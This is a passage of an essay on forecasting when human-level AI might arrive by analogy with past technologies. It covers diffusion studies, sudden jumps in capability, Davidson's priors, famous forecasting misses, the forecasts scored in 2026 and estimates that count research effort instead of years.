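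The AI Futures Project's point about ease of use is weaker than it looks, because the first electric motors were easy to use too. Factory owners could connect one to the old shafts, but they gained little because they changed nothing else. The large gains from electricity came after engineers redesigned the factory. An employee who uses a chatbot to write the same reports a little faster may be using AI the way those early owners used motors.

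However, unlike an electric motor, AI might help to design the workplaces that use it. David attributed the long delay partly to a shortage of experienced architects and engineers, and capable AI could supply such expertise quickly. It could do less about the other causes, because companies would still have buildings and equipment that were too good to scrap, and legislators would still take time to change the law.

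The group's forecast also depends less on adoption by ordinary businesses than the debate suggests, because the group expects AI companies to use their own systems to speed up AI research. Those companies have few regulations to satisfy and plenty of skill. If that works, AI could become far more capable while most offices are still deciding how to use the previous version. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better software can overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the need to learn from real-world use. But they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

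In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes the more basic objection that a gradual start would not show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but something unprecedented can also start slowly. The history of electricity supports a forecast about AI only while AI remains a tool that people have to fit into their work.

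*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, defines *strong AGI* as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology and spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists. They also agree that the result would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, but they disagree about whether that will happen. The three writers from the AI Futures Project gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

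Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after the two sides wrote this, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes question. People directed some of the work, but AI capability had still advanced faster than either side seems to have expected.

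## Intervals measured across many technologies

The interval is under seven years for fission and more than forty for electric motors in factories. To avoid basing a forecast on one case, researchers have measured the same interval for many technologies. Much of this work concerns energy, because governments want to know whether a technology invented today could cut carbon emissions in time.

### From invention to widespread use

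*A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies* describes a UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) project on how long innovations take to reach commercial maturity. The researchers looked at 14 innovations, and Business Standard (2017) reports that the average time from invention to widespread commercial use was 39 years.

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) gives a revised version with 13 technologies, including the car, the cash machine, nuclear power and the mobile phone. Each interval runs from the first laboratory test of a prototype to the point when the number in use, or capacity for power stations, reached 20% of its highest level. The median was 32 years. The shortest interval was 20 years, for the LCD television, and the longest was 69, for the car.

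According to Gross in *Innovation in energy*, the 2015 review counted a power source as mature when it supplied 20% of a country's electricity, and a replacement product as mature when it overtook its rival. The median time to maturity for electricity generation was 50 years under those definitions and 43 under the later ones.

The figure for the car surprised the researchers, since Americans took to cars quickly in the early twentieth century. The figure is so high because the number of cars kept growing with population and income. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the peak year in the data, and did not reach a fifth of that number until 1954. If the peak rises further, the car's interval will get longer, even though its early history will be the same. For the same reason, young technologies look quicker now than they will once their use has peaked.

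The start point also leaves out a lot of earlier research. Solar power took 55 years, counted from the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954, but physicists had known since the 1870s that light can produce a current in selenium.

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied a shorter period, the early years in which a technology becomes established. They measured from the first product made in a continuing series, which excludes one-off machines, until 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. Across 16 technologies, this period averaged 22 years and ranged from 4 years for an oil-refining process to 85 for the stationary steam engine.

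They also tried other reasonable start and end points, such as the first prototype and the year of the steepest fall in cost. With the earliest start and the latest end for each technology, the average interval rose from 22 years to 75. The interval for jet aircraft rose from 7 years to 40. For electric bicycles it rose from 35 years to 114, because inventors built some in the 1890s and mass production in China began about a century later.

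### From one country to the rest

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and mobile networks. They found an average lag of 41 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They estimated the arrival date from the shape of the technology's later growth there, which is a rough method. They discarded 43% of the estimates as implausible or imprecise, and kept some that dated a country's adoption up to ten years before the technology was invented.

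Three of these studies report figures for the car. Together with the household figure from Tech Brew, they give it five different intervals.

| Study | What the interval covers | Years for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Bento and Wilson | Series production to 2.5% of potential US users | 23 |
| Fink and colleagues | Invention to arrival in a country, on average | 39 |
| Gross and colleagues | First petrol car to 20% of the peak US fleet | 69 |
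| Tech Brew | 10% to 90% of US households | 74 |
| Bento and Wilson | Earliest start point to latest end point, US | 82 |

All five measure adoption. They don't measure how long engineers took to make cars fast or reliable, so they aren't a direct guide to how long AI will take to reach human level. They are more relevant to how long businesses might take to use AI widely once it can do the work.

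The studies disagree about whether technologies now spread faster. Fink and colleagues find that the time a technology takes to reach a country falls by about 1.1% with each later year of invention. Steam and motor ships took 119 years on average, personal computers 14 and 4G mobile networks 2. Bento and Wilson find no clear trend. Both findings can be right, because a technology may still take decades to become established in its first market and then reach other countries quickly.

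Some of the acceleration may be an artifact of the data. Norway got the first commercial 4G network in 2009 and the figures end in 2023, so no country can have an interval longer than 14 years. A country that gets 4G in 2030 will raise the average, whereas the steamship's average already includes the countries that waited longest. Solar power and electric cars are also recent exceptions to the trend, at 56 and 37 years. The figure for electric cars would be much higher if the count began with the electric taxis of the 1890s instead of a General Motors prototype of 1973.

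AI seems to be the fastest case. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO), says the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. But this comparison counts from the car's invention and from ChatGPT's release. Counting from AlexNet instead would give ten years for ChatGPT. ChatGPT also needed no new roads or cables, since its users already had the internet.

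That advantage fits a pattern in the older data. Gross and colleagues found a median of 27 years for products that replaced an existing one, such as the LCD television, and 35.5 years for products that created a new market. The second group has only four products, though, and two of them took less than 30 years.

### What the average leaves out

Gross and colleagues measured 13 intervals: 20, 22, 24, 27, 27, 29, 32, 39, 40, 44, 46, 55 and 69 years. If AlexNet in 2012 is taken as AI's laboratory prototype, the median of 32 years implies that use of AI would reach a fifth of its eventual peak in 2044. The middle half of the intervals, from 27 to 44 years, gives 2039 to 2056, and the full range gives 2032 to 2081.

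A larger sample would not narrow this range. The 13 intervals average about 36 years, and individual cases typically differ from that average by about 14 years. A sample a hundred times larger would make the estimate of the average ten times more precise, but the interval for the next technology would still probably differ from it by about 14 years.

The time a technology has already taken also affects which comparisons are relevant. If a technology is 30 years old and still not in widespread use, the six technologies on the list that matured within 30 years are no longer relevant. The other seven have a median of 44 years, which leaves 14 years to go. Subtracting 30 from the full list's median of 32 would leave only two. The argument from flight involves the same mistake, because it subtracts the years AI has already taken from a fixed total.

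A more serious problem is that the list contains only successes. Gross and colleagues left out failed technologies on purpose, partly because the data on successful ones are better. They did include one unfinished case, the LED light bulb, which made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. They entered it as 24 years, its age at the time, although they could know only that it would take longer.

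Statisticians call such a case *censored*. A median can include it even though nobody knows when the technology will mature. For example, physicists have been building experimental fusion devices since the early 1950s, so fusion power goes at the end of the list as "more than 70 years". The list then has 14 entries, and its median is 35.5 years, halfway between 32 and 39. Adding two more technologies that have stalled for as long raises the median to 39.5 years.

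If one technology had stalled for each of the 13 that succeeded, the median for all 26 would be more than 69 years. The correct median therefore depends on how many technologies fail for each one that matures, and nobody has a complete list of failures.

This matters for AI only if the forecaster is unsure whether it will succeed at all. A forecaster who is certain that human-level AI will arrive may reasonably compare it with technologies that arrived. But a list of successes cannot justify that certainty, so the forecaster needs separate evidence for it.

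### Sudden jumps in capability

AI Impacts, which compiled the airspeed records, has also looked for sudden jumps in many other measures of technology, mostly measures of capability such as the height of buildings or the power of explosives. It expresses the size of a jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first nonstop transatlantic flight and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Another five events put a trend between ten and a hundred years ahead. A further 48 produced jumps of at least ten years, but in trends so irregular that the jumps may mean little.

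The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on the trend assumed for that progress. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump equalled about three million years of progress if the earlier trend is treated as linear, but about 5,600 years if it is treated as exponential, with power doubling every 500 years.

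A jump in one measure may also have little practical value. The steamship Great Eastern, which first sailed in 1859, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of the trend. It lost money for years, and shipbuilders took about four decades to build a larger one. The 1858 telegraph cable carried short messages far faster than any ship, but it transmitted words so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

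Some jumps could have been predicted. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it begins coasting at about 7,000 knots or more. Aeroplanes in the 1950s were far slower. Anyone who saw that rockets were gaining range could have predicted that the first to cross the ocean would break the speed record by a huge margin, as a Soviet missile did in 1957.

These results do not show how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain one. This selection exaggerates how often progress is sudden.

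The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. He judged that 19 had made a jump and 13 more might have. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the list. He relied mainly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps.

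Sempere also estimated how long big jumps take to arrive. He left out printing, counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, and got an average of 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance a year. But that average covers only technologies that did jump. He guessed that about 10% of technologies ever make a jump as large and clear as those on Grace's list, so the chance for a random technology is nearer 0.1% a year. For AI he raised the figures to 30% and 2% a year, though he said he had no principled method for this.

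The data on flight show how much such judgements can vary. In the table in *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) marks the Wright brothers as a big jump because he considers them more analytical and capable than anyone before them, but the official speed records show no large jump until 1956.

People may also experience steady progress as a jump. In 1952, Bell Laboratories built a machine that recognised spoken digits, and a 1976 system understood about 1,000 words. Speech recognition kept improving, but most people ignored it until it made few enough mistakes to be useful on a phone, around 2011. A forecaster who tracked error rates would have seen decades of gradual progress, while a typical phone owner would have seen a new technology appear within a few years.

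### Davidson's model: forecasting from years of failure

Forecasters usually want to know how likely something is in the coming years, given that it has not happened yet. Tom Davidson offered a method for estimating this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. A *prior* is a probability that someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's are "semi-informative" because he based them only on how long people have been trying to build human-level AI and how often comparable efforts succeed, not on what AI can do. He defined human-level AI as AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person and for no more money.

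The first step is to choose a reference class, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, or famous unproved conjectures in mathematics. The forecaster uses it to set *p*, the chance of success in the first year of work. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

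m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central value for *p* was 1 in 300, which is like starting with a record of one success in 300 attempts and adding a failed attempt each year. It implies about a one in seven chance that a technology arrives within the first fifty years of attempts. The formula generalises a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which in effect set *p* at one half and would have given the Dartmouth researchers an even chance of building human-level AI in their first year.

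If work on AI began in 1956, 64 years had passed without success by the end of 2020. The chance of success was therefore 1 in 364 in 2021, and 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%, by the end of 2036.

The start date has little effect on this result, unlike in the argument from flight. Starting in 1943, with McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron, gives 4.1%, and starting in 2012, with AlexNet, gives 5.0%. The first-year chance matters much more. Davidson considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable, and those two values give 1.5% and 8.9%. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the reference class, which people can dispute as easily as which technology AI resembles.

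It also depends on what counts as an attempt. A year in which 100,000 people work on a problem should count for more than one in which ten do, so Davidson also defined attempts as increases in the total research done so far and in the computing power used. The table shows the effect with illustrative figures. In each row, the first attempt has a 1 in 300 chance of success.

| What counts as one attempt | Failed attempts, 1956–2020 | Attempts, 2021–2036 | Chance of success by 2036 |
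|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| A 4% increase in total research effort | 185 | 46 | 9% |
| A doubling of the computing used to train the largest model | 59 | 37 | 9% |

The second row assumes that total research effort grows by 4% a year in an ordinary field and by 12% a year in AI. Each year of AI research then includes nearly as many attempts as three years in an ordinary field, which doubles the chance of success by 2036. The third row is based on the number of doublings in computing between the perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s, and GPT-3. It assumes that computing keeps doubling every 5.2 months, its pace since 2020, although that pace may become unaffordable before 2036.

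The last row has a further weakness, which is that its 1 in 300 chance is arbitrary. Forecasters can use histories of other technologies to estimate a chance of success per year, but not per doubling of computing power. With 1 in 100, the result would be 19%. Counting effort or computing is more realistic than counting years, but past cases that could be used to estimate the chance are harder to find.

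Davidson combined several versions of his method and put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 8%. Other reasonable assumptions gave 1% to 18%. He published these figures, which are now dated, more than a year before ChatGPT, as a starting point for people to adjust after looking at AI itself.

Applying the calendar-year version now shows why they have to make that adjustment. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 years of failure, so the chance of success by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. AI went from GPT-3 to settling the Navier–Stokes question between the two calculations, but the formula counts those six years only as six more failures. It gives a 6% chance of success by 2050, while experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 put the chance of a similar milestone by then at roughly 40%.

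## How accurate forecasts by analogy have been

There is limited evidence on whether people who reason from past cases predict better than people who don't. Median intervals and formulas like Davidson's turn past cases into forecasts, but they don't show that this improves accuracy. Much of the evidence consists of stories about experts who were badly wrong. There is also an experiment on strikes and takeovers and, since 2025, a short record of scored forecasts about AI.

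### Three famous misses

On 9 October 1903, a New York Times editorial predicted that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in one to ten million years. Langley's aeroplane had first fallen into the Potomac two days earlier, and the Wrights flew 69 days later. The editorial, quoted in Funnell (2025), *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years*, argued by analogy with evolution, which it supposed would need a thousand years to make a good flier of a bird with rudimentary wings and ten thousand for a bird with none. It gives no reason why engineers should be a thousand times slower than evolution. Its tone is mocking, so the writer may not have meant the figure seriously.

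Wilbur Wright's remark that people would not fly for fifty years was not a forecast by analogy. The evidence for the remark is his own account in a November 1908 speech in Paris, where he said the mistake had made him avoid predictions ever since. Biographers place it in August 1901, on the way home from disappointing glider trials. A month later he told engineers in Chicago that only control was still missing, so the remark may have reflected his mood more than a considered forecast.

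Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". According to the next day's report in The Times, he was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Rutherford was right about that method, but he wrongly generalised from the reactions he knew to all possible ones. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission five years later.

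### The argument that nobody can see it coming

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses such stories to argue that people cannot tell when a major technology is close. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he adds the case of Enrico Fermi. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor.

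Yudkowsky argues that when people say a technology is fifty years away, they usually mean only that they can't see how to build it, which can be just as true two years before success as fifty. He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, so he does not claim that technologies arrive soon after experts dismiss them. He adds that most experts are outside the leading project and don't know its best ideas, and that they judge a problem's difficulty by how hard their work is with present tools, though better tools may soon make it easy. He thinks confident forecasts of timing rarely work more than a year or two ahead.

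He once tested this on a panel of well-known AI researchers who had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other said that programs would not reach 80–90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where they then scored 50–60%. That forecast held for its two years, but programs reached 90% in 2019.

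One objection to these stories is that people remember them because the doubters were wrong. Fermi's case is even weaker evidence of poor judgment. Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single success does not show that he judged badly.

A comment on the essay illustrates the problem with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Suppose in the same way that a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year. The expected wait is 1/0.02, or 50 years, and it stays at 50 until the technology arrives. The chance that it arrives within two years is

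1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

If experts correctly expected a hundred technologies to take fifty years on average, about four would still arrive within two years. A writer who collected only those four could make excellent forecasters look foolish. It would be just as easy to collect predictions that were too optimistic, such as Truax's prediction that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000.

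The die also supports part of Yudkowsky's case, because a forecast that never changes gives no warning. But real technologies often give some warning. Engines became steadily lighter for their power before 1903, and Fermi could measure how close his piles were to a chain reaction. Whether forecasters get such warning depends on whether anyone knows what to measure.

### An experiment on eight conflicts

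To test whether analogies help, researchers need forecasts that they did not select for being wrong. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004; journal version 2007) describes such an experiment. Green and Armstrong suspected that people usually stop looking once they find an analogy that supports what they already think. For example, American officials approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show whether it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

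The experiment used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. Experts read a description of up to two pages and a list of three to six possible outcomes. Some simply chose an outcome. Others listed as many similar past cases as they could, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each case to one of the listed outcomes. The researchers used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

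| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee disputing a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer considering new factories | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Supermarket offered a new way to sell appliances | 33 | 38 | 50 |
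| Two countries disputing a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did little better than chance, and analogies improved the forecasts for seven of the eight conflicts. But most of the improvement came from two conflicts, one involving athletes and the other a dam. Without those two, the average gain falls from 14 percentage points to about 5.

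The number of analogies mattered more than the expert's seniority. Forecasts were 56% accurate when the expert thought of two or more past cases and 38% accurate when the expert thought of only one. Accuracy reached 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the most similar case, though this figure is based on only 23 forecasts. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less. When experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, which happened 22 times, they were right 25% of the time, compared with 45% for the researchers' rule.

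Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to the two methods at random. The people who completed the longer questionnaire and could think of several similar cases may have known more about the subject. The result also depends on the rule the researchers used to turn analogies into forecasts. They chose it in advance, but four other reasonable rules gave an accuracy of only 39–40%.

The biggest limitation for forecasting technology is that the experts chose from a short list of decisions and never had to predict when anything would happen. Strikes and takeovers are also common, so an expert may have seen several from start to finish, but nobody has seen human-level AI arrive.

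Green and Armstrong recount two earlier examples that do concern time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team designing a school course in Israel, whose members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. When Kahneman asked a member who knew of many similar projects how those had gone, the member recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. In a 1994 experiment, 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first thought about similar past tasks were twice as likely to finish in the time they had predicted.

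These results support using past cases, but the cases were numerous and closely matched the ones being forecast. Kahneman's colleague also remembered the teams that gave up, whereas most lists of technologies leave out the failed ones.

### Railroads as a guide to the space programme

*The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish, was an early attempt to apply historical analogy systematically to a new technology. NASA paid for the project, through the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, to learn how space travel might change American society. The contributors looked for clues in how railroads had changed the economy, business organisation and literature.

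Most people who argue by analogy don't study the source case in detail, but doing so changed what the comparison between railroads and space seemed to show. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that if the United States had relied on canals and wagons instead of railroads, its output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower. Many people had assumed that railroads made American economic growth possible. Fogel's estimate therefore gave much less reason to expect an economic transformation from space than the popular account did.

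The book dealt more with effects than with dates, so nobody can score it as a forecast of timing. It also shows how an analogy can fail on a point that seems minor. Railroads earned money from passengers and freight, while only the government would pay for Moon landings. The government stopped paying seven years after the book appeared. Nothing in the history of profitable railroads would have led a forecaster to expect that.

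### What early forecasters of AI relied on

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past predictions about AI for Open Philanthropy, to see whether today's forecasters should correct for a habit of optimism. He found that some early researchers, mainly between 1956 and 1973, expected human-level AI within a few decades, but that later writers have exaggerated how common this was. For example, a 1970 article in Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains other plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

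In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, about 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so the first two groups were wrong and the third has been right so far.

One early forecast rested on an analogy with evolution. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1962 that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were spent in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine like a baby would cost many times as much but could probably be built too, and that going from there to a machine like Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

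Good did not get his date of 1978 from the analogy, because evolution's timetable cannot show how soon engineers will build an artificial lizard. In 1959 he had already guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989 that includes his later date. Like Brooks with his comparison to rockets, Good seems to have found an analogy for something he already believed.

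Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. All three used trends in hardware to estimate when computers would match the brain, so they are not analogies with the history of another technology.

The mathematician Claude Shannon, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, was more cautious than Good and more accurate. He noted in 1963 that artificial neural networks had at most a few thousand neurons, compared with billions in the brain, and that nobody knew how to connect billions even if they had them. He did not expect spectacular results from such networks within ten or twenty years, and there were none. He mentioned the history of transport only to warn that people tend to predict faster trains and dismiss aeroplanes as too fanciful.

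Muehlhauser thinks he would have agreed with Shannon if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time, though he admits that nobody can set aside hindsight. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collected forecasts, because most come from a few small groups of people.

### Is long-range forecasting possible at all?

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that technical knowledge cannot settle how far AI will go, because people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about history: how far back to look for a pattern, and whether technological progress speeds up, stays steady or stalls. AI researchers, they argue, have no special expertise in these questions.

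Their examples include forecasts that overestimated growth and forecasts that underestimated it. The American historian Henry Adams generalized from the growth in coal output to a law of acceleration, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72% of the population. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. Internet use at least has a known maximum, since it can't exceed 100% of the population. For technology as a whole, Fisher and Severini point out that a forecaster who chooses an S-curve has already assumed the slowdown the curve is supposed to predict.

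This is a good criticism of forecasts that rely on one pattern across centuries. It has less force against a forecast that names a measurement and a date, because events can show whether that forecast was right. The critics also claim that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must assume that technology will keep improving exponentially, which is too strong. If present systems are already close to human level, steady improvement would be enough, and how close they are is partly a technical question.

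Brooks has made such forecasts since 1 January 2018, when he published predictions with specific dates about driverless cars, AI and space travel. He grades them every January, most recently in 2026. He based them on his experience of how slowly new technology reaches the public, so they are partly analogies. He was right that driverless cars would spread much more slowly than their makers promised. But he predicted that no driverless taxi would carry people between any two places they chose, even within a limited part of a major American city, before 2032. Waymo was offering this in San Francisco by 2024, although its cars can get instructions from remote staff.

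### The forecasts scored in 2026

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake from Good's and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

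| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

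The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents settled one of these, the Navier–Stokes question, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most correctly expected that AI would not have had a large effect on employment or output by now. An analogy with the slow spread of steam and electricity would have led to the same forecast. This makes it the best recent result for historical analogy, although Todd does not say how many forecasters were thinking of that history.

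Todd's own errors came from misreading trends in AI rather than from analogies. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. The history of flight would have misled him, because progress in flight returned to the older, slower trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain at a low score may signal a large one later.

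All these forecasts cover the same short period of unusually fast progress. One surge can make dozens of forecasts wrong together, so these misses are much weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number spread over several decades would be. Many of the questions were also about test scores, which have risen faster than AI's ability to do ordinary office work.

At least one prominent forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, described AI progress month by month, based on trends and on estimates of how much AI would speed up its own development. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company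 would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

Forecasts of human-level AI are much harder to score because the later dates haven't come yet. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In one survey, the median moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If forecasters were making full use of what they knew, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that the older forecasts were too late, but it could also mean that forecasters share an enthusiasm.

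Current forecasts vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a median forecast of 2050, but its members may have reasoned in quite different ways, so their result is not evidence for or against forecasting by analogy.

Kokotajlo's group, which relies on models of AI research, now expects a different milestone far sooner. The milestone is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all considered it likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Their forecast will be easy to check by the end of 2027, whereas the panel's median could take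 decades to test.

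## Counting effort instead of years

A forecast that assumes AI will take the same 66 years as flight took to get from the first aeroplane to the Moon landing treats all years as equal, although a handful of people were trying to build aeroplanes in 1903 and hundreds of thousands were working on the Moon landing in the 1960s. A forecaster can instead count the work that went into flight and estimate how long AI research would take to match it. Davidson's model similarly counted increases in research effort as attempts.

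### What flight cost and what AI costs

The Wright brothers spent about $1,000 of their own money on the 1903 Flyer and the trip to Kitty Hawk, roughly $36,000 in 2025 dollars. Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Adjusted for inflation, that is more than eight million times what the Wrights spent.

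Apollo spending peaked in 1966, when NASA as a whole received about 4.4% of the US federal budget. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the peak at roughly $42 billion a year adjusted for inflation, ten times the early level. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, but contractors employed most of the workforce, which totaled 400,000 people according to *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (Fox Business, 2019).

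AI now gets more money than Apollo did. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips for AI, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 total would pay for Apollo twice. But much of this hardware is used to serve customers, which Apollo didn't have, rather than for research.

Those customers also help pay for the next round of investment. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold when he wrote in 2026.

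Nobody has a reliable count of AI researchers. One rough indicator is the number of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which rose from about 9,500 in 2020 to about 21,600 in 2025, or 18% a year. The computing used to train leading models has grown nearly fivefold a year since 2020. Human research effort across all fields grows much more slowly, at about 4% a year according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

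### Sixty-six years of work in seven

Suppose effort starts at one unit a year and grows continuously at a rate *g*, so that after *t* years it has reached e^(gt) units a year. The total work done by then is (e^(gt) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to T, the work of T years at the starting level, gives

t = ln(1 + gT) / g

With T = 66 and *g* = 0.5, *t* is about 7 years. A *g* of 0.5 means growth of about 65% a year, slightly faster than the planned growth in the four companies' investment.

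Doubling the number of researchers usually produces less than double the output, because some duplicate one another's work. If output grows as the square root of effort, the effective growth rate halves to 0.25 and *t* rises to about 11 years.

| What the forecaster counts as effort | Growth per year | *g* | Time to do 66 years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human research in all fields | 4% | 0.04 | 33 years |
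| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | 18% | 0.17 | 15 years |
| The example, with diminishing returns | 28% | 0.25 | 11 years |
| The example, without diminishing returns | 65% | 0.5 | 7 years |
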